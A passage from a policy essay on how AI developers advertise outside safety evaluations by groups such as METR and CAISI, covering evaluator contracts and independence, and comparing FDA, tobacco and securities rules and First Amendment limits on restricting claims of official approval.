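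| Version and date | Every mention includes the exact version and the date, and permission ends when the model changes materially | The parties may disagree about which changes are material |
| Full report | It may mention the test only if the evaluator's report is public and the mention links to it | Few buyers may follow the link |
| Public correction | If it describes the test wrongly, the evaluator may publish the version, scope, main findings and terms | The evaluator may be afraid to use the right |

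The full report doesn't have to include everything. According to a summary published by UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute recommends being open about a test's purpose and method but withholding sensitive details, such as biological or hacking data and ways to get past safeguards.

The right to correct a developer publicly matters most for an evaluator bound by confidentiality terms. METR lets its staff comment on a company only on the basis of public information, and warns them that even confirming they don't have access to something can reveal a secret by elimination (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). These rules are sensible, because developers wouldn't share unreleased models with evaluators who might leak information about them. But if a developer misdescribed an unpublished METR test, the rules would make it hard for METR to explain the error. An exception that applies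 once the developer mentions the test publicly would solve this.

A contract should also settle who can edit the report. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies structured chances to correct factual errors while preventing undue influence on the conclusions. They would also require auditors to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit.

METR got fairly close to this in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study the AI agents they used internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), none of the companies had the right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft one week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. The companies could still remove non-public information about themselves, and METR noted a removal only if it considered the missing information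 highly relevant to its conclusions.

Any company could also have left the exercise without the public finding out, as long as it did so before approving non-public information for the report. A company that expected a bad result could therefore have withdrawn unnoticed, though this doesn't mean that one did. All four companies that METR names stayed in, but the same option in future exercises would make the list of participants less informative than it looks.

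These better terms didn't carry over to METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI could review and approve. Such reviews can be harmless. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, staff member Lucas Sato listed what METR had removed: details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and background on an interim report. Sato said the removals didn't change METR's conclusions or tone. Readers had to trust Sato on this, but the specific list was much more reassuring than a general promise would have been.

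All of these terms concern what METR may publish, and none limits how the companies may describe its work. METR also refers to a set of principles for its work with AI companies, which would be a good place for a rule on how those companies may use its name.

One evaluator can't easily impose such a rule alone, because a developer might choose a tester that doesn't ask for it. A shared standard would help. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, announced a standard called AEF-1 at its launch. It covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). These conditions would help a reader a lot in judging whether to trust an evaluation. A clause about the developer's advertising would be a natural addition, since a transparent report is of little use to a customer who sees only a misleading sentence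 about it.

Governments have also started to write common guidance for evaluators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of nine countries and the European Union, published best practices in July. But the guidance doesn't cover how to interpret the results, which is the step where people come to treat a tested system as an approved one.

### The cost of objecting

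A contract helps only if the evaluator is willing to enforce it, and an evaluator that depends on access may prefer to stay quiet. Suppose that correcting a misleading launch post is worth $B$ to the evaluator, that a public objection has a probability $q$ of ending its access, and that it expects to test $n$ more models, each worth $v$. It gains from objecting only if

$$B>q\,n\,v$$

If a correction is worth as much as one evaluation and the evaluator expects ten more, a 10% risk of losing access cancels the benefit. A developer wouldn't have to threaten anyone, because a small doubt about access to the next model would be enough. The inequality leaves out the damage to the evaluator's reputation if people later learn that it kept quiet, which could be large for an organisation whose main asset is credibility.

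METR acknowledges this pressure in its report on the companies' internal agents, writing that its work relies on strong relationships with them and that this affected how it designed the exercise and which removals it contested. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither "solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies. Leaving out weak claims is normal editing, but a tester with no relationship to protect might have left out fewer and compared the companies freely.

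AI companies have less influence over METR's income than over its access to their models. METR reports that it has accepted no funding from AI companies, although it uses significant amounts of free computing on their models. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to donations from employees of AI companies, within limits, and was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Its rules now bar donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

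METR did 12 of the 15 model evaluations on its website in partnership with the developers. The other three had no company involvement and covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese open-weight models that METR could test without anyone's permission. METR can also evaluate American models after release without the developer's involvement, but it would not have access to the raw reasoning or the versions without safeguards. METR labels each evaluation as a partnership or not, and a developer quoting one could easily add the same label.

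METR's experience also suggests that an evaluator can object and keep its access. In May 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had given METR non-public material for the review. METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not "adequately support its conclusion" and criticised the report's analytical rigour. In September, METR published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 done in partnership with Anthropic.

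This example covers only one disagreement with one developer, and METR criticised a technical argument rather than Anthropic's marketing. Objecting to a launch post on the day a company is trying to sell a new model could annoy it much more. Evaluators could lower that risk by agreeing on the same terms, so that a company couldn't escape them by changing testers. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms for auditors partly to stop companies from shopping for favourable ones. If those terms also required evaluators to correct misleading descriptions, corrections would be routine and companies would have less reason to see them as hostile.

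## How have drug, device, tobacco and securities laws dealt with claims of official approval?

An evaluator that fears losing access may stay quiet about a misleading launch post, but lawmakers don't have that worry. Since the 1930s, they have written rules to stop drug makers, stockbrokers and cigarette companies from exploiting a regulator's reputation. The strictest rules ban any mention of the regulator's decision, even if it is accurate. Milder rules, called no-approval clauses, let a company say that it registered a product or passed a review, but not that this amounts to approval. The mildest rules only require the company to print a notice about what the regulator did or didn't do.

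### Bans on mentioning approval

In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred Americans. Congress responded the next year with a law that required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it, and forbade them to advertise that they had done so. According to the U.S. Code's amendment notes, the final version of the ban covered "any representation or suggestion" on a label or in an advertisement that an approval was in effect, or that the drug complied with the approval provisions.

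The ban seems odd because it covered a true and useful fact, but it was easier to defend in 1938, when a drug application became "effective" after 60 days unless the FDA had objected. An effective application might therefore mean only that no official had stopped it in time. Readers could also have thought "effective" meant that the drug worked, which companies didn't have to prove until 1962. That year, Congress also required the FDA to make a positive decision on each drug, and it changed the ban's wording from an "effective" application to an approved one. From then on, the ban kept companies from citing an actual FDA decision. Congress extended it to medical devices in 1976.

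By the 1980s some members of Congress wanted to lift the ban on mentioning FDA approval. In 1985 a House subcommittee approved a bill by Representative Henry Waxman to let companies do so for prescription drugs. The senior Republican, Edward Madigan, warned of "an outstanding problem", according to Pink Sheet's *"FDA-approved" labeling legislation*. The FDA had let many drugs onto the market before 1962 on evidence of safety alone, and it was still reviewing whether some of them worked. Labeling one of those drugs "FDA approved" would have been accurate, but most patients would have taken it to mean that the drug was effective.

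The full committee passed the bill a week later without discussing this problem, Pink Sheet reported, and Reagan's *Statement of Administration Policy* (1985) contained no objection. The House then passed a version that would have required drug labelling to include the statement "FDA approved", but the Senate committee had reservations, according to Pink Sheet, and the bill never became law.

Congress repealed the ban in November 1997, and the repeal took effect in February 1998. The Congressional Research Service's *Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997* describes the old law and the repeal without giving a reason. The most likely reason is that approval had become a judgement that doctors and patients had good reason to know about. Under the ban, a company with an approved drug could not cite its approval to distinguish the drug from an old, unapproved one.

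Nobody seems to have measured how the ban affected people's beliefs. The 2011 survey of what Americans think FDA approval means came more than a decade after the ban was repealed, and no comparable survey exists from before the repeal.

A smaller ban from 1953 is still in force. After inspecting a factory, FDA officers must give the owner a written report of any unsanitary conditions they saw, and sometimes an analysis of food samples. U.S. Code's *Prohibited acts* makes it illegal to refer to any such report or analysis in labelling, advertising or other sales promotion. A food company therefore can't advertise that inspectors found nothing wrong, even if the report supports the claim. Congress presumably expected advertisers to present a clean report on one visit to one factory as the government's judgment of the food.

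### Bans in Britain, Australia and Canada

Other countries still restrict mentions of drug approval. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry's code of practice covers the promotion of prescription medicines, mostly to doctors. It bars promotional material from referring to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which licenses medicines in Britain, unless the agency specifically requires it. The code is an agreement among companies, so it works much like the contract terms an AI evaluator might ask for, except that the industry adopted it collectively. A separate authority decides complaints, many of them from rival companies, and publishes its rulings.

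Britain's ban on naming the MHRA in medicine advertisements deprives doctors of very little information. Advertising an unlicensed medicine is illegal there, so doctors can already assume that an advertised medicine has a licence, and naming the MHRA would add only prestige. The same ban for frontier AI would deprive buyers of much more information, because developers can sell both tested and untested models, and buyers would lose a way of telling them apart.

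Australia's Therapeutic Goods Act bars advertisements from suggesting that a government or government authority has recommended or approved a product, unless an authority permits or requires the statement. The ban includes foreign governments, so it also covers the phrase "FDA approved". Writing "TGA approved" is a breach even if the Australian regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), did evaluate the medicine.

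Australian medicines carry a number on their labels that shows they are on the official register. "AUST R" before the number marks a registered medicine, which the regulator has evaluated. "AUST L" marks a listed medicine, such as most vitamins, for which the maker has only certified that it holds evidence. A shopper who doesn't know the code could easily take both as approval. In 2018 Australia added a category in between, for listed medicines whose evidence the regulator has checked, and allowed their makers to say so on the label. Despite its strict ban, Australia found that it needed an exception for companies that had gone through more scrutiny.

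Canada's Food and Drug Regulations allow "No reference, direct or indirect, to the Act or to these Regulations" on a drug's label or in its advertising, unless the law itself requires one. The rule clearly bars "Approved under the Food and Drugs Act." "Approved by Health Canada" names the regulator rather than the Act, but is probably an indirect reference to the Act. However, the rule doesn't cover a vague phrase such as "officially tested" unless someone can connect it to the Act.

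### No-approval clauses for medical devices

The FDA approves only the riskiest devices, such as heart valves, after reviewing evidence that each one is safe and effective. Most other devices it reviews get a lighter check called 510(k) clearance, after a section of the law. The maker notifies the FDA before selling the device, and the FDA decides whether it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. That older device may have been on the market since before May 1976, when Congress first required premarket review of devices, so it may never have been approved itself.

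Since 1977 the FDA has had a rule against presenting clearance through premarket notification as approval. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification*, a finding of equivalence "does not in any way denote official approval", and a maker may not suggest that it has such approval because it followed the notification procedure. A maker may write "FDA cleared", because that is true, but not "FDA approved". The Gray Sheet's *FDA "Seal Of Approval" Applies To PMA Devices Only, Agency Says* reports that when the 1997 law let companies advertise approvals, FDA staff said this applied only to devices that had gone through the full approval process.

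The rule stops companies from calling a cleared device "approved", but it depends on readers knowing the difference between the two words. Unlike an engineer at a device company, a patient probably doesn't, and the regulation does nothing to help a patient who reads "FDA cleared" and thinks the FDA tested the device.

Private reviewers can also take part in clearance, because the 1997 law told the FDA to accredit outside organisations to review notifications for lower-risk devices. The device maker chooses and pays a reviewer from those the FDA offers, but the reviewer must not have a financial tie to any device manufacturer. The reviewer only makes a recommendation, and the FDA makes the decision within 30 days, according to a summary on FDA Law Blog (2022). It's illegal for a reviewer to submit a materially false report, leak trade secrets or take a bribe. A device that goes through this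 process gets the same clearance as any other, so the rule against calling clearance approval also applies to it.

The FDA has similar rules for steps that involve even less judgement. Device makers must register their factories, and each receives a registration number. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Misbranding by reference to establishment registration or to registration number* bars them from using either to create an impression of approval. The Code's *Misbranding by reference to filing or to statement number* likewise barred cosmetics companies from presenting voluntary filings about a product's ingredients as approval. Congress made such filings mandatory in 2022, but the older rule is a useful model for AI because it dealt with companies that had volunteered information to the government and might want credit for it.

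### The tobacco clause

Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco products in June 2009. The agency, which people associate with safe and effective medicines, would now inspect cigarette factories, and a cigarette company could have truthfully printed "FDA regulated" on its packs. In the law's findings, Congress warned that consumers could take such statements to mean that the FDA endorsed the product, or could be misled about how harmful it was.

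The tobacco clause is therefore broader than the device rule. A company may not make any express or implied statement, directed to consumers, that conveys or would mislead them into believing any of these things:

- the FDA has approved the tobacco product
- the FDA deems it safe for consumers
- the FDA endorses it for consumers
- the product is safe or less harmful because the FDA regulates or inspects it, or because it complies with the FDA's requirements

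The last item covers claims that the device rule does not. Even a cigarette company that follows every FDA requirement may not use that fact to suggest that its cigarettes are safer. An equivalent rule for AI would bar a developer from presenting its model as safe because the developer complies with California's SB 53 or has signed the EU's code of practice.

The tobacco clause covers only statements "directed to consumers", so a cigarette company's letter to shop owners or presentation to investors would fall outside it. If an AI law copied this clause, a developer could comply and still mislead the companies and investors who read its system card.

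The clause still matters when the FDA makes a favourable decision. In October 2021 the agency authorised an e-cigarette for sale for the first time, after reviewing the maker's evidence that it could benefit adult smokers who switched. The FDA said in its announcement that this did not make the product safe or "FDA approved". Tobacco companies had already challenged the clause in court as a restriction on free speech. The clause's effect on smokers' beliefs is hard to judge because it began at the same time as the FDA regulation it was meant to keep companies from advertising.

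### Silence from the securities regulator

Securities law deals most directly with companies that treat a regulator's silence as clearance. A company that offers shares to the public in the United States files a registration statement with the SEC. By law the statement takes effect after 20 days unless the SEC acts, although in practice the SEC controls the timing. The 1938 drug law had the same arrangement, which tempts sellers to claim official approval. A salesman could tell a buyer that the government had looked at the shares and found nothing wrong with them.

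Under the Securities Act of 1933, the fact that a registration statement is in effect doesn't mean that the SEC found it accurate or approved the shares, and it is illegal to tell a prospective buyer otherwise. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 extended this rule to any "action or failure to act" by the SEC. Many states at the time let officials block the sale of shares they considered unfair or too risky. Congress instead required companies to disclose the facts and let investors judge the shares for themselves. This system would work badly if investors thought that the SEC had already judged the shares.

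If this clause had applied to weapons scanners, it would have covered Evolv's announcement that it was "pleased that the FTC did not challenge" its technology. It would also cover a developer's claim that CAISI tested a model and raised no objection. The regulator only has to show that the company presented the regulator's silence as approval. It doesn't need to show whether it looked for a problem or what it would have done if it had found one.

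The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 prohibits registered advisers from claiming that the federal government has sponsored, recommended or approved them. But they may say that they are registered if this is true and they don't misrepresent "the effect of such registration". This softer approach suits a statement such as "UK AISI tested this model" better than a complete ban does, because the developer can still report the test but is responsible for any false impression of what it means.

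### Statements that companies must print

The SEC also requires a notice on the front cover of every prospectus, the document that describes an offer of shares. The notice must state that neither the SEC nor any state regulator has approved or disapproved of the shares, or judged whether the prospectus is accurate, and that any claim to the contrary is a crime. Although the notice has appeared on prospectuses for decades, there is surprisingly little evidence on whether investors read or understand it.

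The notice on dietary supplements dates from a 1994 law. Before then, the FDA could treat a supplement as an illegal drug if its maker claimed that it affected the body. The new law let companies make such claims without asking the FDA first, as long as they could support them, told the FDA within 30 days of starting to sell the product and printed the notice. Lawmakers wanted the notice to stop shoppers from assuming that the FDA had checked the claim, but the experiments suggest that it mostly fails.

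The statements required for emergency products have to explain more, because the FDA has made a favourable decision about them. In an emergency such as a pandemic, the FDA can authorise an unapproved product if it "may be effective" and its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, a much weaker standard than the one for approval. When the FDA authorised Covid-19 tests in 2020, it typically required makers to state in their advertising that the test had not been cleared or approved, that the FDA had authorised it for emergency use, and that it could detect only this virus. Makers also could not advertise the test as "safe or effective" for detecting the virus, although the FDA thought it might well be.

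An emergency authorisation can also end quickly. The FDA authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for some hospital patients with Covid-19 on 28 March 2020 and withdrew the authorisation on 15 June, after concluding that the drug was unlikely to work. A claim printed in April that the drug was "authorised by the FDA" would have been false after that date. The required statement for tests addressed this problem by saying that the authorisation lasted only until the emergency ended or the FDA withdrew it.

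| Required notice | Tells readers what the regulator didn't do | Tells readers what the regulator did | Tells readers what the evidence doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospectus | Yes | No | No |
| Dietary supplement | Yes | No | No, though it adds that the product isn't meant to treat disease |
| Covid-19 test under emergency authorisation | Yes | Yes | Yes, other viruses |

The notice on emergency tests looks the most promising of the three, because in experiments people understood a plain statement about a gap in the evidence better than a statement about a regulator. But it too can fail when sellers ignore it. In March 2020 the FDA let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, without review if they told users that the FDA hadn't reviewed them. By May officials were complaining that some sellers had falsely claimed FDA approval or authorisation. The FDA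 then began requiring companies that sold the tests commercially to apply for authorisation, partly because of the false claims and partly because many of the tests didn't work well.

### How the FDA enforces these rules

The FDA's most useful legal tool is the ban on misbranding. According to the U.S. Code's *Misbranded drugs and devices*, a drug or device is misbranded if its labelling is "false or misleading in any particular", and it is illegal to ship a misbranded product across state lines. The offence is therefore selling the product with the misleading words attached. The FDA can ask a court to seize the goods or stop the sales, and a company can be guilty even if it didn't mean to mislead anyone. This gives a company a much stronger reason to correct a single misleading sentence than an order not to repeat it would.

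Because of the no-approval clauses, the FDA does not have to show that a misleading claim would probably affect what customers do, as officials must under the FTC's general law on deception. With a cleared device, the FDA only has to show that the company created an impression of official approval, because the regulation provides that any such impression is misleading and makes the device misbranded.

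The FDA can also object to what a label leaves out. In an archived guide to device labelling, the FDA explained that a label can create a false impression through ambiguity, misdirection, or failure to tell buyers facts relevant to its claims. On this view, a label that omits certain consequences can be as deceptive as one that makes extravagant claims. Applied to AI, this would cover a launch post that cited a safety test but left out that the testers had broken the safeguards.

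The FDA usually begins with a published warning letter that identifies the misleading words and normally gives the company 15 working days to reply. In *Avoiding Misbranding* (2022), the law firm Goodwin discusses several such letters and notes that makers may be tempted to call a device approved after the FDA has reviewed a notification, or even after they have only registered their factory and listed the device. The firm advises companies to check every line of their websites and marketing material. These letters take the FDA little effort and embarrass the company quickly. But the agency was still sending them 45 years after it wrote the rule, so the rule hasn't stopped every company from making the claim.

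In 2021 the FDA sent letters telling about 25 firms to stop offering device makers "registration certificates" that gave a false impression of official approval. The certificates looked like government documents, and some carried the FDA's logo, but the FDA does not issue such certificates. At most, they showed that the maker had filled in a form and paid a fee. They were especially tempting during the pandemic, when unfamiliar suppliers of masks and tests were looking for ways to reassure online buyers.

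The clause stating that registration does not mean approval was written for device makers, and these firms made only certificates. The FDA may still have had a case against them, since federal law prohibits both misbranding a device and "the causing thereof". A similar trade in certificates could easily develop around New York's list of frontier developers.

### Why competitors' lawsuits often fail

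Regulators have limited staff, so it would help if honest companies could sue rivals that exaggerate. The Lanham Act, the US federal trademark law, lets companies sue each other over false advertising. But courts have often refused to hear these suits when they concern claims of FDA approval, starting with *Mylan Laboratories v. Matkari* in 1993.

In the late 1980s, the generic drug maker Mylan suspected that some of its rivals were cheating to get their drugs approved. Several of them had in fact bribed FDA reviewers or submitted false data. Pink Sheet reported that Mylan sued in June 1989 for $200 million, alleging that its rivals had broken antitrust and racketeering laws and falsely promoted their drugs. The trial judge, Smalkin, dismissed the case in 1992.

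On appeal, Mylan argued that its rivals had implied "proper FDA approval" just by putting their drugs on the market with the usual package inserts. The appeals court called this theory "too great a stretch". Mylan had not identified any statement in the rivals' advertising that the FDA had properly approved their drugs, and the approvals, however they had been obtained, were in force. The court revived the claims that the rivals had falsely advertised their drugs as equivalent to the brand-name versions, because those claims rested on actual statements. In March 1994 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal by some of the defendants (*American Home Products Corp. et al. v. Mylan Laboratories, Inc., et al*, 1994).

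The same reasoning would defeat a suit against an AI developer that sold a model and let customers assume the government had checked it. Customers may well assume this, just as patients assumed that drugs had reached the market honestly, but the developer would have made no claim for a court to judge.

Only the federal government can enforce the drug law, so a company can't sue a rival for breaking it. The appeals court also worried that if judges let Mylan argue that selling a drug amounts to claiming it is lawfully approved, every breach of the drug law would become false advertising, and competitors could sue over it. This concern has influenced many later cases.

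In *PhotoMedex v. Irwin*, decided by a California-based appeals court in 2010, PhotoMedex accused the maker of a competing medical laser of falsely telling customers that the laser had FDA clearance. The maker had relied on the clearance of an earlier laser. Under FDA rules, a maker initially decides for itself whether a change is large enough to need a new clearance. The FDA had investigated and taken no action. The court refused to decide whether the new laser needed its own clearance, because that was the FDA's job. But it said a competitor could sue over a false claim of approval if everyone agreed that approval was necessary and that the FDA hadn't given it.

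The court could not resolve this dispute because the old laser had FDA clearance and nobody with authority had decided whether that clearance covered the new one. It could easily have dealt with a laser that the FDA had never reviewed. A similar dispute could arise over the two models that have shared the name GPT-5.6 Sol. A rule for AI would need to specify in advance which changes to a model end the right to cite an earlier test, or judges may decline to decide the question afterwards.

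Defendants have relied on these decisions. When Endo sued Actavis over advertisements for a generic version of its painkiller Opana ER, Actavis argued in its appeal brief that Endo's claim was "bound-up" with matters under the FDA's authority and expertise, and that the advertisements weren't false. The first argument has force because two courts might reach different answers on a scientific question that the FDA has yet to decide.

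The Supreme Court weakened the defence in 2014, when it let the juice company POM Wonderful sue Coca-Cola over a juice label that FDA rules covered. It reasoned that competitors' suits and FDA enforcement complement each other, partly because competitors know the market better than the FDA does. The Court also noted that the FDA approves drug labels in advance but not juice labels, and lower courts have since treated drugs more cautiously. Tushnet (2020), in *FDA preemption/preclusion after Pom Wonderful*, discusses a case in which Exela, whose approved injection feeds fragile newborns, wanted a court to force Sandoz to recall a rival product. She concludes that drug companies still have a powerful defence in FDA law.

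AI developers would find it harder to use that defence, because Congress hasn't put any agency in charge of approving models or policing what companies say about them. A competitor could therefore sue over "approved by CAISSI" with a reasonable chance of success if it could show that it had lost customers because of the claim. With "tested by CAISSI", the competitor would have to show that customers took the phrase to mean approval, and to do so without the test results unless the developer or the government handed them over.

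## How far can the law restrict a true statement about a test?

A company that sued a rival over the phrase "tested by CAISSI" would have to show that customers took it to mean approval. Lawmakers could remove the need for that proof by banning the phrase, much as Congress did with claims of FDA approval in 1938. But the Supreme Court began to protect ordinary advertising under the First Amendment in the 1970s, so a law that stopped a developer from stating a true fact would now face a serious challenge. Requiring the developer to add a fact would have a better chance of surviving in court.

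### When the government may ban a claim

In December 1973, during a fuel shortage, New York's utility regulator ordered electric companies to stop advertising that encouraged people to use electricity. It kept the ban in 1977, after the shortage had eased, and one of the companies sued. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980), the justices struck down the ban using four questions that courts still ask:

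1. Does the advertisement concern something lawful, without being misleading? If not, the government may ban it.
2. Does the government have a substantial interest in restricting it?
3. Does the restriction directly advance that interest?
4. Could a narrower restriction serve the interest as well?

The regulator had a substantial interest in saving energy, and less advertising would probably mean less demand. But it had also banned advertisements for electrical equipment that could have cut energy use, so the ban was too broad.

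Later decisions relaxed the last question a little. The rule must reasonably fit the government's goal, but it doesn't have to be the mildest rule possible. The government still has to prove that the harm is real and that the restriction will meaningfully reduce it.

How far the government can restrict a true statement about an AI test depends mostly on how misleading the statement is. The government may ban claims that are inherently misleading or have deceived people in practice, but it may not completely ban a claim that might mislead some readers if the company could present the same information without deceiving anyone.

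### The lawyer with a true certificate

Gary Peel, an Illinois lawyer, truthfully described himself on his letterhead as a "Certified Civil Trial Specialist By the National Board of Trial Advocacy". The Board, a private body, required experience in at least 15 complete trials, 45 hours of recent training and a day-long examination. The next line listed the three states that had licensed Peel. The Illinois Supreme Court censured him, partly because readers might confuse the private certificate with official permission to practise.

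In 1990 the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the censure by five votes to four, though no opinion had a majority. Four justices thought the letterhead wasn't misleading, because anyone could check the certificate and people know that governments issue licences while private bodies issue many certificates. Justice Marshall agreed that Illinois couldn't ban the claim, but worried that the word "National" might suggest a federal agency. Three dissenters thought the claim was inherently misleading, because an ordinary client wouldn't know the Board or be able to check its criteria easily. The fourth dissenter, Justice White, counted five justices who thought the letterhead was at least potentially misleading.

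The Federal Trade Commission had supported Peel, arguing that consumers benefit from the information a certificate conveys. The justices who ruled for him still said that a state could require a disclaimer or check whether the certifying body was genuine. They also warned that a certificate issued to anyone who paid could mislead readers even if the lawyer really held it.

Like the board that certified Peel, METR is private and publishes its methods. "Tested by METR" is also easy to check, so a complete ban on the phrase would probably fail. A developer that names CAISI has a slightly weaker case. The justices who saw nothing misleading in Peel's claim relied on readers being able to tell a private certificate from an official one, and CAISI is part of the government. Readers also can't look up the results of its classified tests, so the dissenters' objection that the claim was hard to check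 would be stronger.

### When the government may require a fact

Governments have more freedom to make a company add facts than to make it keep quiet. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who recovered no money would owe no legal fees, but he didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could require him to mention the costs, reasoning that a company has only a minimal interest in leaving accurate facts out of its advertising. Such a disclosure must be factual, reasonably related to preventing deception, and neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome.

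The Court limited a state's freedom to require factual notices in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California required licensed pregnancy clinics, including ones that opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. Unlicensed centres had to state that California hadn't licensed them. The Court ruled against both requirements by five votes to four. It found that the notice about abortion didn't concern the clinics' own services and was controversial.

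The notice for unlicensed centres is closer to an AI disclaimer, because it truthfully described something a government had not done. But the Court found that California had shown only a hypothetical harm and that the notice was too burdensome. A billboard that said just "Choose Life" would have needed 29 more words, in as many as 13 languages. The Court added that it wasn't questioning purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

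Florida had earlier lost a similar case in the U.S. Supreme Court, *Ibanez v. Florida Dept. of Bus. & Prof. Reg* (1994). Silvia Ibanez, a lawyer and accountant, put "CFP", for Certified Financial Planner, next to her name in the phone book. The state's accountancy board reprimanded her and pointed to its rule that such claims need a notice stating that the certifier has no government backing and listing the certifier's requirements. The justices found no evidence that the title had misled anyone. The board's only three witnesses were current or former employees of the state's regulator. The notice would also have been too long for a business card.

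Better evidence can change whether a court upholds a restriction. In 2002, after Florida produced two consumer surveys, a federal appeals court upheld the state's requirement that dentists who advertised private credentials include a notice of the kind that Green and Armstrong studied.

### Disclaimers before bans

The FDA refused to allow four health claims for dietary supplements, including one that fibre may reduce the risk of colorectal cancer, because it found too little scientific agreement behind them. Durk Pearson and Sandy Shaw, who sold supplements, challenged the refusal. In *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the agency had to consider whether disclaimers could keep the claims from misleading shoppers before it suppressed them. The government had argued that health claims affect shoppers so strongly that they can't exercise judgement.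 The court compared this to saying that people shop under hypnosis, and called the argument almost frivolous. It said that if the FDA feared shoppers would assume it had approved a claim, it could require the label to say that it hadn't.

The court refused to rehear the case, as The Tan Sheet's *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999) reported. Some in the industry expected the FDA would have to permit any claim with some evidence behind it, but Harrison (2000), in *The Pearson Decision*, complained that 18 months later it still hadn't allowed any of the disputed claims. The agency eventually began to accept claims with added qualifications. Assadourian and colleagues tested a fish oil label with this kind of wording, and it left readers with almost the same belief as a vague slogan did. So adding qualifications, which the judges preferred to a ban, may do little for shoppers.

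The judges doubted that the government could show that disclaimers would bewilder consumers and fail to correct a misleading claim, but they didn't rule it out. The experiments on the standard supplement notice provide some of that evidence, though they don't prove that a better notice would fail.

The ruling also doesn't protect a company that cites research selectively. POM Wonderful, a juice company, advertised medical studies as evidence that its products could treat or prevent heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. The same court, the D.C. Circuit (2015), found that many of the advertisements mischaracterised the evidence, and upheld most of the FTC's order against the company. A developer that quoted testers' praise but left out that they had broken its safeguards would risk the same treatment.

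### The tobacco companies' challenge

Tobacco companies sued about two months after Congress passed the 2009 law on claims about the FDA. They challenged only its ban on suggesting that FDA regulation makes tobacco safer. They argued that the FDA's standards were meant to make tobacco less harmful, so almost any favourable remark about those standards could count as an illegal hint. Because the companies didn't challenge the law's bans on claiming the FDA's approval or endorsement, the courts didn't have to decide whether those bans were constitutional.

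In January 2010 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky struck down the part they had challenged. The law covered statements made "through the media", and Judge Joseph McKinley thought this could include journalists, doctors and politicians. Restrictions on what they say have to pass a much stricter test than restrictions on advertising, and the government hadn't tried to show that the law passed it. In a footnote, he also asked why the unchallenged bans weren't enough. He noted that the law made no exception for products the FDA had approved as lower-risk.

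The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed this ruling in March 2012. In *Discount Tobacco City & Lottery v. USA* (2012), the judges read the law more narrowly. They reasoned that only the industry makes labels and advertisements that sell tobacco to consumers, so the law restricted only commercial speech. They found the banned statements misleading and false. The FDA must ensure that drugs are safe and effective, but it has no such duty for tobacco, so its inspections don't make a cigarette safe. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *Discount Tobacco City & Lottery v. United States of America* (2012), the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2013.

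The Sixth Circuit also rejected disclaimers as a milder alternative to a related part of the law, which requires FDA permission for claims that a product is lower-risk. It accepted Congress's finding that consumers had misinterpreted such advertisements even when they included explanations. The judges in *Pearson* had been much more optimistic about disclaimers, but their case didn't involve a deadly and addictive product or decades of evidence about how its makers had misled people. A legislature regulating claims about AI tests would have far less evidence.

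### Four possible rules for AI

A ban on false claims of approval, such as "approved by CAISSI", would almost certainly survive, because the First Amendment doesn't protect false advertising. The ban could also cover "safe because CAISSI tested it", since a test doesn't make a model safe any more than an inspection makes a cigarette safe. To avoid McKinley's objection, the law should apply only to developers and sellers. Otherwise it might cover the journalists who wrote in June that the government had approved OpenAI's list of partners. It would also need an exception if Congress ever gave an authority the power to approve models, because a claim of approval could then be true.

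A law that stopped developers from naming a government tester at all would probably fail. "Tested by CAISI" can be true, and a developer can make it clearer by saying which version was tested, which risks the tests covered, and that the centre does not give approvals. The government would also have to prove that the phrase misleads people, and nobody has collected that evidence. NIST's regulation against using its test results to sell products would face the same problem if officials applied it to this phrase.

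The best argument for such a ban applies when the results are classified, because readers then can't check the claim and a disclaimer can't tell them what the testers found. A ban limited to tests with no public report would therefore have a better chance in court, but a judge might reply that the government could publish the basic facts instead.

The government might instead offer a test only to developers that promise not to advertise it. METR, a private tester, could set this condition freely because the First Amendment restricts only governments. CAISI would have less freedom because the Supreme Court has held that a government can't always require people to give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit, even one it has no duty to provide. A clause that protected secret test questions would be easier to defend than one that only stopped the developer from discussing the test.

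A required disclaimer has a good chance of being upheld if it is short and factual, such as "CAISI tested an early version for hacking ability and does not approve models." A notice that listed every test and its limits could be too long, like the one Florida wanted from Ibanez. The government would also need evidence that readers misunderstand the claim without the notice, which an experiment on launch posts could supply. The research on supplements could weaken the government's case, because a notice that doesn't correct readers' misunderstanding is hard to justify as a cure for deception.

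A duty to link to the tester's full report would take up only one line, and the developer could still describe the test in its own words. The developer might object that the report contains someone else's opinions. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down a California order requiring a gas and electric company to put a consumer group's newsletter in its billing envelopes. A link is easier to defend, because a developer that didn't want its customers to read the tester's criticism could avoid the duty by not citing the test in its advertising.

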